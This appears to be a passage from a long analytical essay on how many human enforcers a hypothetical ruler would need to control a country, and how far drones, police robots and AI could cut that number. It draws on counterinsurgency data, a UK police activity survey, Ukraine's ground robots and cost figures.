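Each post needs enough soldiers to defend it, however quiet the area. *Military Lessons of the Arab Rebellion in Palestine 1936*, a British military report, describes a stone hilltop post about 24 yards square, ringed with barbed wire and large enough for a platoon, or roughly thirty soldiers. With thirty soldiers in each post, Lawrence's estimate of 600,000 would become 900,000. Much of a garrison is asleep or guarding the walls at any given moment, so considerably fewer soldiers can go out.

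The rule based on population and the rule based on area give the same answer at one particular population density:

inhabitants per square kilometre = 1,000 × crew ÷ (enforcers per thousand × area one post covers)

Lawrence's one twenty-man post for every 10.4 square kilometres and the rule of twenty enforcers per thousand inhabitants give the same total at about 97 inhabitants per square kilometre. Below that density, Lawrence's method requires more enforcers. The lands in his estimate had about seven people per square kilometre, if his own figures are right. The invented country has 125, so for the country as a whole the population rule requires more, one million enforcers compared with about 770,000 by Lawrence's method.

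Its provinces may look nothing like the average. Suppose one is a desert of 100,000 square kilometres with 200,000 inhabitants, and the capital has four million people in 400 square kilometres. With crews of twenty, the rules give:

| Rule | Desert province | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty enforcers per thousand inhabitants | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Lawrence's spacing, one post per 10.4 km² | 193,000 | 770 |
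| Every point within half an hour on foot, at 5 km/h | 102,000 | 410 |
| Every point within half an hour by vehicle, at 40 km/h | 1,600 | 20 |

At Lawrence's spacing, controlling the desert takes almost one enforcer for every inhabitant. With vehicles and passable ground, it takes fewer enforcers than the population rule gives. The population density below which area sets the requirement falls from 51 inhabitants per square kilometre for crews on foot to less than one for crews in vehicles. Whether area or population sets the requirement therefore depends on transport as much as on population density.

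The last entry for the capital, a single post with a crew of twenty, is plainly unrealistic. The crew could reach any street within half an hour, but it would have to handle the crimes, quarrels and protests of four million people. The coverage model accounts for distance but not workload. In a city, workload is the main constraint, and it grows with the population.

Ordinary policing follows the same pattern. McGrath compared American city police forces by population and by area. In the mid-2000s New York had about 4.4 officers per thousand residents and Los Angeles about 2.4, so New York had less than twice as many for its population. But New York had about 46 officers per square kilometre and Los Angeles about 8, or about six times as many for its area. City governments evidently base the size of their police forces much more on population than on area.

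### What the campaigns show about area

The highest force densities in the data of Kneece and colleagues come from places where hardly anyone lived. Morocco had 655 enforcers per thousand people in Western Sahara, a desert larger than the United Kingdom. In the 1980s it built a sand wall there that eventually ran for about 2,700 kilometres, and lined it with soldiers and radar so that it could guard a line instead of the whole desert. Dhofar had 270 enforcers per thousand people. Both forces were far too large by the rule of twenty, which makes sense if the number of enforcers needed depended on the ground they had to cover.

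Dhofar also shows that Lawrence's posts were probably much closer together than a later army would need. The province covers about 99,000 square kilometres, so 13,500 enforcers came to one for every seven square kilometres. Lawrence's plan would have put almost two in every square kilometre. The government won with about a fourteenth of that density. It had helicopters and local militias, and most of the fighting took place in a belt of mountains behind the coast, so it never had to hold the empty interior as tightly as the mountains.

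Across Friedman's 171 campaigns, the number of troops per square kilometre did not predict who won, which counts against using area as a general measure. One soldier per square kilometre would be a vast force in the desert province, at 500 per thousand inhabitants, but a negligible one in the capital, at 0.1 per thousand. Still, an average over so many kinds of territory could easily hide an effect confined to the emptiest ones. Finding it would require testing whether extra troops per square kilometre help more in sparsely populated areas.

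### Mountains, forests and roads

In the model, rough terrain shrinks the area each post covers. If a patrol that drives at 40 kilometres an hour on the plain has to climb on foot at 4 kilometres an hour, its post reaches a hundredth of the area in the same time. Ridges and trees also block the view. Rebels are on foot too, but they can choose where to be, and the patrol has to find them.

The best-known evidence that terrain matters comes from James Fearon and David Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), which covered 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They estimated that an otherwise typical country had a 13.2% chance of a civil war starting in a given decade if about half of it was mountainous, and 6.5% if it had no mountains. They took this as evidence that civil wars break out where conditions such as poverty and a weak state favour guerrillas, more than where ethnic divisions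 are deepest. However, they studied whether wars start, so their estimates don't show how many more enforcers, if any, a mountainous country needs to defeat a rebellion.

The link between mountains and war is also uncertain. Buhaug and Lujala (2005), in *Accounting for Scale*, judged the evidence on terrain and natural resources generally weak, because results changed with the sample and with how researchers coded the data. They attributed this to researchers using national figures to study wars that mostly occupy a small part of a country. For instance, a national figure for Russia, which is largely flat, doesn't reflect the mountains of southern Chechnya.

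National measures of ruggedness can also miss good cover on flat ground. Chris Blattman, an economist who did fieldwork in northern Uganda, describes roadside grass so tall that rebels could hide a few steps from a vehicle, a house or an army unit before an ambush. The same district would look easy to police on a map of slopes. *Terrain ruggedness and land cover* (Shaver, Carter and Shawa, 2019) provides data on both vegetation and ruggedness for squares one kilometre across, which lets researchers study the places where fighting happens.

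Even a solid correlation between mountains and war might have little to do with how hard it is to chase guerrillas. Carter, Shaver and Wright, in *Places to hide* (2019), argue that rugged country helped distinct ethnic groups form and survive, and influenced their later political status. If a mountain people rebels because the government excludes it from power, more garrisons would not remove the cause. Fighting also seems to be most common in moderately rugged places, perhaps because the highest mountains have too few people to feed an armed group or give it anything worth attacking.

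Travel time fits the coverage model more closely than ruggedness does, and the evidence on it is somewhat better. Halvard Buhaug, Scott Gates and Päivi Lujala found in 2009 that civil conflicts far from the government's main stronghold lasted longer. For *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel* (2021), Carl Müller-Crepon, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman digitised old road maps of Africa and calculated travel times from each capital to the homelands of the country's ethnic groups, and within each homeland. They found that armed conflict was more likely for groups that were hard to reach from the capital but well connected among themselves.

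A new road can therefore help either side. A road from the capital to a remote province brings the army closer, while one between the province's own towns helps rebels to organise. Governments also tend to spend less on remote regions, and these regions are more likely to want independence, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of access. Müller-Crepon and colleagues tried to address this by simulating the road networks that would have existed if planners had considered only geography and population. Their result supports the idea that access matters, but it does not show how many enforcers are needed per hour of travel.

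### Why cities are different

A city puts many people within reach of each post, but they live in separate rooms that nobody can see into from the street. If the capital's four million people live four to a home, it has a million homes. The rule of twenty gives 80,000 enforcers, or 8,000 teams of ten. If each team took half an hour per home and worked eight hours a day, searching every home once would take eight days and leave nobody for other duties. Anyone they were looking for could move to a home they had already searched.

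No government keeps up house-to-house searches across a large city for long. In 1973, at the height of the conflict in Northern Ireland, the security forces carried out about 75,000 house searches, or roughly one for every six homes in the province. They searched some houses repeatedly, and the searches made many Catholics angrier with the army. Enforcers who know which house to search can avoid hundreds of other searches, so informants may be even more useful in a city than in open country.

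Force densities have varied widely between urban campaigns, and no campaign establishes how many enforcers a city requires. In January 1957 France gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where nationalists were bombing cafés and shooting officials. About 8,000 soldiers and 1,500 police faced a population of around 900,000, or nearly 11 per thousand. By October they had destroyed the bombing network through mass arrests, widespread torture and a system that made selected residents responsible for each building. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official who resigned in protest, counted 3,024 people who had disappeared in custody.

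The Baghdad security plan of February 2007, part of the surge, used roughly 90,000 American and Iraqi enforcers in a city of about six million, or 15 per thousand. This was a higher ratio than in Algiers, but Baghdad also had a war between Sunni and Shiite militias, and many of its police sided with one of them. Among the smaller Iraqi cities, Ramadi had 7 per thousand and Tal Afar 29. Urban campaigns thus cover much the same range as rural ones per inhabitant, but they have far more enforcers per square kilometre. Baghdad had well over a hundred, more than sixty times Lawrence's figure, and was still one of the most dangerous cities in the world.

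Crowds are the other difficulty. If 1% of the capital's people gather in one square, the crowd is 40,000 strong. A force of 80,000 working in three shifts has fewer than 27,000 on duty at a time, and most of those are guarding or patrolling elsewhere. In the desert province, the same 1% is 2,000 people, who would have to travel for hours to meet. Algiers stayed fairly quiet for three years after Massu's campaign, but in December 1960 huge nationalist crowds came out of the Muslim quarters. The army could not disperse them by arresting a network, and France left Algeria in 1962.

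### Watching and responding

Turkish soldiers on the Arabian railway could often see their enemy but do nothing about him. *Seven Pillars of Wisdom* describes a raid in the spring of 1917 near Madahrij, a station with 200 Turkish soldiers, not far from another with 1,100. That morning the Turks spotted Lawrence's party of some forty raiders on a hilltop and fired at them from about 4.5 kilometres away, without effect. Most of the raiders stayed, ate lunch in view of the line and slept in turns while the Turks went on shooting and blowing bugles. After dark the raiders blew up a small bridge and about 200 rails, then rode off. Neither garrison came out to stop them, although together the two had more than thirty times as many men.

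The coverage model therefore needs two areas for each post, the area it can watch and the area its crew can reach in time. For a sentry on foot, the two are often similar. A drone with a good camera can make the watched area hundreds of times larger without changing the area the crew can reach. If drones watched the whole desert province, reaching any point within half an hour would still take 102,000 enforcers on foot, or 1,600 in vehicles.

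Sensors help somewhat with the second area, because noticing and confirming that something is wrong takes up part of any response time. Suppose that takes ten of the thirty minutes. A vehicle then has only twenty minutes to travel, which cuts its range to 13 kilometres and raises the number of posts needed in the desert from 80 to about 180. If a drone reduces the delay to one minute, 85 posts are enough, but even with no delay, the desert would still need 80.

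Early warning could greatly reduce the number of bases needed. Lawrence's camel parties travelled about 80 kilometres in an easy day and relied on staying out of sight of the Turkish posts until they struck. Lawrence allowed for Turkish aeroplanes, but these could not stay overhead day and night. If a drone spots a raiding party a full day's ride from its target, trucks have a day to reach the target, and a single base could cover the whole province. The number of bases would then depend on how many raids the rebels could mount at once rather than on the area. Lawrence deliberately kept as many raids going at once as he could, and the government would need ten columns to meet ten parties riding for different targets, even if it spotted them all early.

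Rebels would respond by giving less warning. They could travel as ordinary traffic, or live next to what they meant to attack, as urban rebels already do. Someone who walks out of a block of flats with a weapon may be two minutes from the target, and until then a drone overhead can film only the roof. Faster transport helps little because the nearest patrol is already close. The patrol still has to find the right staircase, get through the people on it and decide whom to stop. An armed drone could arrive in seconds, but firing into the building would probably also hit the neighbours.

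## Which enforcement tasks machines could take over

A police officer who found the right person in that building would still have to restrain him if he struggled, take him to a cell and write a report. The drone outside only watches. How many enforcers machines could replace depends on how much of the work the machines can do and whether a much smaller staff could do the rest.

### Where the hours go

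The UK interior ministry has measured how police spend their time. For the Home Office's *Police Activity Survey (second edition)* (2026), officers and operational staff in 35 of the 43 forces in England and Wales logged 6.1 million hours during one week in February 2023. Grouped by kind of work, the hours divide like this:

| Task | Share of hours | What it mostly demands |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to and investigating particular incidents, including arrests | 46.9% | Judgement about people, physical handling, restraint |
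| Paperwork, meetings, supervision and training | 24.6% | Writing, checking, deciding |
| Visible patrol | 6.7% | Perception, being seen |
| Custody of prisoners | 4.2% | Physical handling, restraint, care |
| Gathering intelligence | 2.9% | Perception, judgement about people |
| Special operations and events | 1.2% | Handling crowds, restraint |
| Guarding crime scenes and people in hospital | 1.1% | Attention over long periods |
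| Carrying out warrants | 0.4% | Entering, searching, physical handling |
| Stop and search | 0.1% | Judgement about people, physical handling |
| Everything else | about 12% | Mixed |

These figures describe a winter week in a country at peace and exclude London's Metropolitan Police. They also don't show how long arrests take, because the survey counts an arrest as part of the incident that led to it. Earlier British studies also found a large share of desk work. Tarling's review of them, *Police Work and Manpower Allocation* (1988), found that uniformed officers spent little time on patrol and up to half their time inside police buildings, mostly on reports and administration.

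If machines took over all the patrolling, guarding, intelligence gathering and desk work, they would free about 35% of police hours, or about 42,000 enforcer-years among the invented country's 120,000 police. About 70% of the saving is desk work, which needs software but no robots. The estimate is generous because officers would still have to check what the software wrote, and much of the training and supervision would be needed as long as the force kept its officers.

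Soldiers holding hostile territory spend much of their time on guard. Armies plan this work with troop-to-task tables, which list the posts, gates and patrols and the number of soldiers each one needs. One person works perhaps 1,800 hours a year, but a post needs someone for all 8,760, so keeping one guard there takes nearly five people. A hundred posts with two guards each therefore need almost a thousand people. They spend most of their shifts waiting for something to happen, which a camera with an alarm can do instead.

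Many soldiers do support work, as most of the Americans in Iraq did. Machines that stood watch and moved supplies might therefore replace a larger share of an occupying army than of an English police force.

### Police drones and traffic robots

In the United States, some police forces send a drone to an emergency call ahead of the patrol car. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had completed a step required for such a programme, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Orlando's police launched drones more than 900 times between October 2025 and June 2026, which is three or four times a day, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). Tucson has just started a programme and expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's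 *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

A pilot programme using drones in Oceanside, California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). If response time is counted until the drone arrives, the figure measures how soon police can see the scene, and an officer may still take as long as before to reach it.

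Some calls only require police to see the scene. In the Home Office survey, 84% of the time spent on automatic alarms and 76% of the time spent on abandoned calls went into the initial response, which includes driving there and finding out what happened. A drone that shows an empty shop and an unbroken window could save much of this time. But about half of all the time police spent on incidents went to tasks that involved a complication such as drugs, domestic abuse or mental illness. These tasks took 56% longer on average, and an aerial view would help little with most of them.

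Drones have also helped police in Sterling Heights, Michigan, find suspects who had run away (FireRescue1, *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views*, 2026), but an officer still has to catch them.

Chinese police are trying out robots on the ground. Hangzhou, a large city in eastern China, put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026 (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). They direct cars and spot offences, but human officers handle enforcement. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes one of them, a 1.88-metre machine on wheels that can notice an e-bike rider without a helmet and give a polite warning. It has no gun and cannot arrest anyone. At one rush-hour crossing, a robot directs traffic on one side and a senior police officer directs it on the other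 (People's Daily, 2026, *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad*).

Another humanoid traffic police robot patrolled at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026. It can follow preset routes, watch junctions, warn offenders and answer questions from the public, according to *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026). Its manufacturer recommends it for giving repetitive advice at the roadside.

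A rider can ignore one of these robots and ride on. Many people probably comply, but the city is full of cameras and human police, so the trial can't show how people would treat a robot without officers to back it up.

Checkpoints also combine tasks that machines do well with tasks they do badly. Cameras can read number plates and compare faces with a list, and a barrier can block the road. People are still needed to search under the seats, judge how a nervous driver responds to questions, and remove a driver who refuses to get out.

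### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots on a much larger scale. The robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). They completed 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

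Ukraine's ground robots mostly do transport work. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion for ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and only 2% are combat. The brigade's robots carried 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. They work best on known routes that require few decisions, so supply is the occupation task they could most plausibly take over.

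Robots have also attacked without soldiers beside them. In an all-robot assault by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade in late 2024, two machines got stuck in the mud, but Russian fire destroyed none. The US Army's Red Diamond (2025) notes that soldiers still had to secure and hold the ground afterwards. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that later attack.

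Ground robots don't last long at the front. One Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, although its General Staff's separate tally lists only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Most insurgents have far less firepower than the Russian or Ukrainian army, so a ruler policing a country would probably lose robots more slowly, although rebels can also buy small drones.

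### People behind the machines

Most of these machines need someone to steer them, so few are autonomous units in the sense used here. Bidochko reports that each additional drone in Ukraine generally needs another operator. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Fort Worth's police have a team of ten for two drones, according to GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026). Larger fleets also need more technicians and planners, according to Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*.

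If a drone needs its own operator whenever it flies, keeping one over a street day and night takes nearly five operators, as many people as a guard post needs. The operators are safer than guards, but the ruler saves no labour. If one operator could supervise twenty drones, the same five people could cover twenty posts, which would otherwise take almost a hundred guards.

That saving depends on how often the machines need human attention. If each unit needs a minute per hour, twenty units take up a third of an operator's time. During an uprising each might need ten minutes, and one operator could then manage only six. Better AI would let an operator manage more units in both cases by handling more alarms itself, but a ruler who had hired only enough operators for quiet months would still have too few in a crisis.

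Some tasks need less supervision because people can make the decisions beforehand. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes control exercised in advance from control at the moment a moral problem arises. An officer can decide in advance that a machine at a fence should sound an alarm when anyone crosses it. But if the task is to judge which of two shouting neighbours to believe, people have to step in during the argument, when they may have too little time or information to decide well.

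Ukraine has chosen to keep humans involved in decisions to shoot, partly because civilians still live in the contested areas, according to Small Wars Journal. A ruler who cared less about bystanders could drop that rule and need far fewer operators. The machines' mistakes would then kill people regardless of what they had done, as American bombs did in South Vietnam.

### Why arrest is the hardest task

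To arrest someone who resists, an officer has to catch him and use enough force to stop him without badly hurting him. The officer then has to search him, move him and keep him alive in custody. The drones and robots that American and Chinese police use do none of these tasks.

Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines in Ukraine. Defense One (2026) quotes the 3rd Assault Brigade's account of an attack on a Russian dugout. Robots destroyed the dugout, and the survivors surrendered as another robot approached. Aerial drones led them to the Ukrainian lines, where the Ukrainians took them prisoner. The machines did not have to touch anyone, because the Russians expected to die if they stayed and had somewhere to go if they surrendered.

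Protesters who sit down in a road may not have this fear, and the same machines could then only kill them, leave them there or call in people. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar choice for American soldiers in Afghanistan, when Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of an apartment building that might have had families inside. The soldiers could shell the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. A force that could not go in would have to shell or withdraw.

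A force of armed machines can keep people out of a place and kill people it has identified, but it is a much cruder way to rule than policing because it cannot easily match the penalty to the offence. If the machines shoot people for breaking a curfew, someone who is already outside has little more to lose by attacking a police station. Killing suspects also means that nobody can question them about who else was involved.

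Police can also release someone they arrested by mistake. In the earlier example, most of the people the software flagged as insurgents were innocent. Police could question everyone on that list and let most of them go, though this would take a lot of work and frighten many people. Armed drones working from the same list would kill the innocent along with the insurgents.

A modern state can punish people without using physical force. It can freeze a bank account, cut off a phone or get someone dismissed, much as the Stasi blocked promotions and university places. Software could do a lot of this, and such punishments might be enough to control people with savings and careers. They require banks and employers to cooperate, and they work less well on people who have little to lose or who live outside the formal economy. People who have lost everything may also become more willing to take risks,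 and the ruler then needs a way to detain them.

Drones can clear a square by dropping tear gas, but this doesn't detain anyone, and the crowd can return the next day. To separate a few violent people from a peaceful majority, enforcers have to go into the crowd and pull them out.

Searching a building is nearly as hard for a machine as making an arrest. A small robot can go through a door first and show what is behind it, but a full search means opening cupboards, lifting floorboards and recognising a weapon in a box of tools, often while the family objects.

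Detention may be relatively easy to automate, because a ruler can design a prison so that machines need little dexterity to open doors, monitor prisoners and deliver food. Human staff would still have to break up fights, treat the sick and move prisoners who refuse to walk.

Police could conduct interviews and enquiries with fewer people. An AI system could question a suspect over a screen, compare the answers with other evidence and draft the case file. But someone would still have to bring the suspect to the screen, and a frightened witness may not talk to a machine that offers no protection.

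The Home Office's figures give only a wide range for how many people a ruler would still need. Custody, warrants and stop and search take 4.7% of police hours, and arrests take an unknown part of the 46.9% spent on incidents. If machines did everything else, between about 5,600 and 62,000 of the invented country's 120,000 police would remain, not counting their supervisors and training.

The ruler would depend on fewer people but ask more of each, because the work left to them would be the kind people are most likely to refuse, such as taking their neighbours away.

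### Better minds or better hands

Robots may not stay so limited. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could keep itself running and growing if all humans died, which is a much harder goal than policing a country. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

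Cotra's optimism rests largely on her view that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their AI lags behind their hardware. Companies already make thousands of these robots or more a year, so if she is right, a better model could make many existing machines useful at once. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes the same possibility as a danger, and warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve an adversary. It adds that researchers still have many problems to solve before general AI models for robots become practical.

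Lee agrees that software will improve but is doubtful about robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip something firmly without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. A robot also has to run for a full shift and last for years without constant repairs. Lee notes that the small delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier still aren't everywhere. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and keep people for the rest.

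That last percentage point matters in an arrest. If the invented country's police made 500,000 arrests a year and robots handled 99% of them safely, 5,000 people would still be injured, killed or wrongly let go. Lee also accepts that robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. A ruler could redesign a prison this way, but couldn't redesign every home in the country or the people who live there.

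Most of the work Lee has in mind also involves objects that stay still, whereas suspects twist, run and hit back, and their friends may join in. A heavy humanoid robot that lost its balance in the struggle could seriously hurt the person it was holding. A crowd might also attack robots more readily than soldiers, since breaking a robot only damages property.

Machines with good enough hands might make arrests with less violence than people do, if the ruler wanted that. Officers sometimes shoot because they are afraid for their lives, whereas a robot could keep trying to restrain someone while being hit. Ukraine lost six ground robots trying to rescue one trapped soldier before the seventh brought him out, and a ruler with plenty of machines could accept similar losses to take someone alive.

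Before then, a ruler might use AI to direct human officers. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything those people do at a reasonable cost. Police forces run this way would need far fewer experienced officers, since a new recruit could follow instructions on whom to stop and which room to search. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, and any recruit could still refuse to make an arrest.

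## What a year of enforcement costs, human and machine

A robot can cost less than half as much per hour of guard duty as an American soldier, provided one person can supervise several robots. It is little or no cheaper than a badly paid soldier in a poor country. Both comparisons depend on how many hours the robot and the soldier each work and how much it costs to keep the robot running after purchase.

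### Hours on duty

If people work 1,900 hours a year each, slightly more than the guards in the earlier example, a round-the-clock post needs about 4.6 of them. A machine that is available 60% of the time covers 5,256 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the post needs about 1.7 machines. One machine therefore covers the hours of about 2.8 people:

(8,760 × 0.6) ÷ 1,900 ≈ 2.8

The result depends entirely on the two assumptions. The Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates*, the US military's price list for its own personnel, implies about 1,770 working hours a year after leave and holidays, which would raise the figure to 3.0 soldiers per machine. But soldiers on operations work much longer hours. A soldier on twelve-hour shifts seven days a week works 4,380 hours a year, which lowers the figure to 1.2.

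Availability is harder to estimate because a robot has to recharge, breaks down and may have to stay indoors in bad weather. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech claims its Walker S2 humanoid can work without interruption because it changes its own battery, according to China Daily. That would remove charging breaks but not repairs. One machine covers the hours of 4.1 people at 90% availability and 1.4 at 30%.

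### What people cost

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2023) put the cost of a typical enlisted service member at $110,400 in 2023. More than a fifth of this pays for pensions and health care in retirement. The figure leaves out spending by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which made up $321 billion of the $551 billion the president requested for military compensation in 2024. Much of that spending goes to disabled veterans, so a war that injures many soldiers raises costs for decades.

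The Department of War lists a cost of $91,408 for a soldier of the same grade in fiscal year 2027, but warns that this is not the full cost and that managers shouldn't use it to choose between kinds of workforce. When the department hires such a soldier out to a foreign government, it must by law recover the full cost, and it charges $106,085.

Soldiers also need mechanics, clerks, recruiters and instructors. In CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), an infantry brigade of 4,560 soldiers costs $580 million a year to run, or $127,000 per soldier. With its supporting units and its share of overhead such as basic training, the brigade takes 15,910 people and $2.92 billion a year, or $184,000 per person. Neither total includes the cost of buying weapons.

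Deployment raises the cost even inside the United States. CBO's *Estimating the Costs of Troop Deployments to U.S. Cities* (2026) estimates that deploying 1,000 members of the National Guard, a mostly part-time reserve force, to an American city costs $18 million to $21 million a month, or $216,000 to $252,000 per person a year. These troops mainly patrolled on foot and brought little heavy equipment, but the military had to pay for their food, transport and lodging, with lodging at $129 to $196 a night.

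A war overseas costs several times more. The Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, told a Senate hearing that keeping a soldier in Afghanistan cost about $850,000 a year. *Cost of Troops in Afghanistan is Rising*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, puts the average at $1.2 million. CSBA's later analysis, *Each U.S. Troop In Afghanistan Now Costs $2.1 Million*, found that the cost held steady at $1.3 million from 2008 to 2013 and jumped in the final year of the war. These averages probably overstate the cost per person because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the usual troop count omits more than 100,000 soldiers who supported the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq from elsewhere in the region.

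An English police officer costs roughly as much as an American soldier stationed at home. West Midlands Police (2020) estimated that each additional officer cost £74,886 a year, or about $96,000 at the time. This covers pay, recruitment, training, equipment and extra support staff, but not vehicles or buildings. The Home Office put the average officer's pay, national insurance and pension contributions at £50,200 in 2016/17, so probably about a third of the West Midlands estimate is for other expenses.

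Figures for poor countries are much less reliable. Global Security Review's *The Fiscally Unsustainable Path of the Afghan Military and Security Services* gives an unofficial estimate of about $4,000 a year for a soldier of the former Afghan republic, including wages, weapons, ammunition and uniform. The United States paid each of the Sons of Iraq a similar amount, $3,600 a year.

American spending on the Afghan forces implies a higher cost. According to The Washington Times (2015), Congress appropriated at least $60.7 billion over a decade to train, equip and pay the forces, which then had about 322,000 soldiers and police on paper. That is about $19,000 per person a year. The true average was probably higher, because the forces were smaller in the early years and the American inspector general considered the headcount unreliable.

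| Enforcer | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Afghan soldier, unofficial estimate | $4,000 |
| Afghan soldier or police officer, from US appropriations | about $19,000 |
| English police officer, 2020 | about $96,000 |
| US enlisted service member at home, 2023 | $110,400 |
| US infantry brigade with support and overheads, per person, 2021 | $184,000 |
| US National Guard member in an American city, 2026 | $216,000–252,000 |
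| US soldier in Afghanistan, 2008–2013 | $850,000–1.3 million |

Even the soldier in Afghanistan may cost more than the table shows. Under Quinlivan's schedule for rotating troops, an army employs four more soldiers for each one abroad. At $110,400 each, the five cost $552,000 a year in pay and benefits, excluding the cost of deployment. But the four at home can also deter other enemies or train, so it would be unfair to charge all of their pay to one occupation.

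### What robots cost to buy

Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, is the four-legged robot that American police most often buy. Its list price has been near $75,000, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026), but police departments budget three to four times as much. Police in Tampa, Florida, requested $213,257 for one (Creative Loafing Tampa Bay), and Austin approved up to $304,619 for one with accessories and training (Community Impact, 2025).

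Police in Wichita, Kansas, asked for $650,000 for two robot dogs, almost certainly Spots, according to DroneXL (2026). The city council approved only one (NBC Palm Springs, *Wichita Approves Purchase of Robotic Police Dog “Spot” for Bomb Squad Use*, 2026).

Chinese robots are far cheaper. The Mexican city of Guadalupe paid $145,000 for four police robot dogs, or about $36,000 each, according to AFP's *Robot dogs to help Mexican police at 2026 World Cup* (2026). heise online's *FIFA World Cup 2026* identifies them as the Go2 model, made by the Chinese company Unitree.

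Even that was well above Unitree's usual price. The company had revenue of 1.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026), and 42.25% of it came from 17,946 quadrupeds (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*). That is about 28,000 yuan ($4,000) each. Guadalupe paid about nine times that average, though the average covers every model and customer.

Prices for humanoids vary almost as much. Unitree's sold for an average of 167,600 yuan, or about $23,000, over the same nine months (CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026)). UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in about $95,000 each, including services, in the first half of 2026. This is their revenue of 590.3 million yuan (UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026)), or $87.6 million, divided by 921 sales (KrASIA's *UBTech’s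 full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026), for both the conversion and the sales count).

In 2025 the equivalent figure was about $109,000, based on the totals in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Company revenue divided by the number of robots sold is a better guide to price than headline contracts. UBTech's 264 million yuan deal in Fangchenggang, near the Vietnamese border, also covers a data-collection centre and an education project, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*, so it gives no price per robot.

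An American startup sells a humanoid robot for military use, the Phantom MK-1, for about $150,000, or leases it for $100,000 a year (The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*). Leasing one for two years would therefore cost more than buying it. The company may expect the robot to wear out quickly or need costly repairs, or it may want a large profit.

### A worked example

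The purchase price is a one-off cost, so it has to be spread over the years the machine lasts. The cost of one machine for one year is then:

price ÷ years of service + maintenance + energy + communications + supervision

Suppose an American police force or army unit buys a four-legged patrol robot for $300,000, close to the Austin price. Assume it lasts five years and yearly maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price. Electricity costs $500 a year and the data connection $1,500. One operator, who costs $110,000 a year, supervises ten robots at a time.

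Depreciation costs $60,000 a year and maintenance $30,000. Electricity and data bring the machine's annual cost to $92,000 before supervision. The machine is on duty for 5,256 hours a year, and supervising it takes a tenth of an operator's time throughout. This supervision adds up to about 526 hours, or 28% of an operator's working year, and costs about $30,400.

A machine costs about $122,400 a year in total, slightly more than the $110,400 for a soldier. But it covers the hours of 2.8 soldiers, so the hours one soldier works in a year cost about $44,000 when a machine covers them, or 40% as much. A round-the-clock post would cost about $204,000 a year with machines and $509,000 with soldiers.

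### Why supervision matters most

The next table changes one assumption from the original example at a time and keeps the others fixed. Maintenance is always 10% of the purchase price. The original example cost $44,000 per enforcer-year of hours.

| Assumption | Unfavourable case | Cost | Favourable case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $325,000 | $47,000 | $75,000 | $20,000 |
| Service life | 2 years | $77,000 | 10 years | $33,000 |
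| Availability | 30% | $78,000 | 90% | $33,000 |
| Machines per operator | 1 | $143,000 | 50 | $35,000 |

Only the change in supervision makes the robot more expensive than a soldier, because a machine with its own operator saves no labour. No discount on the robot can fix this, as a shorter form of the calculation shows:

cost per enforcer-year = yearly cost of the machine without supervision ÷ 2.8 + yearly cost of an operator ÷ machines per operator

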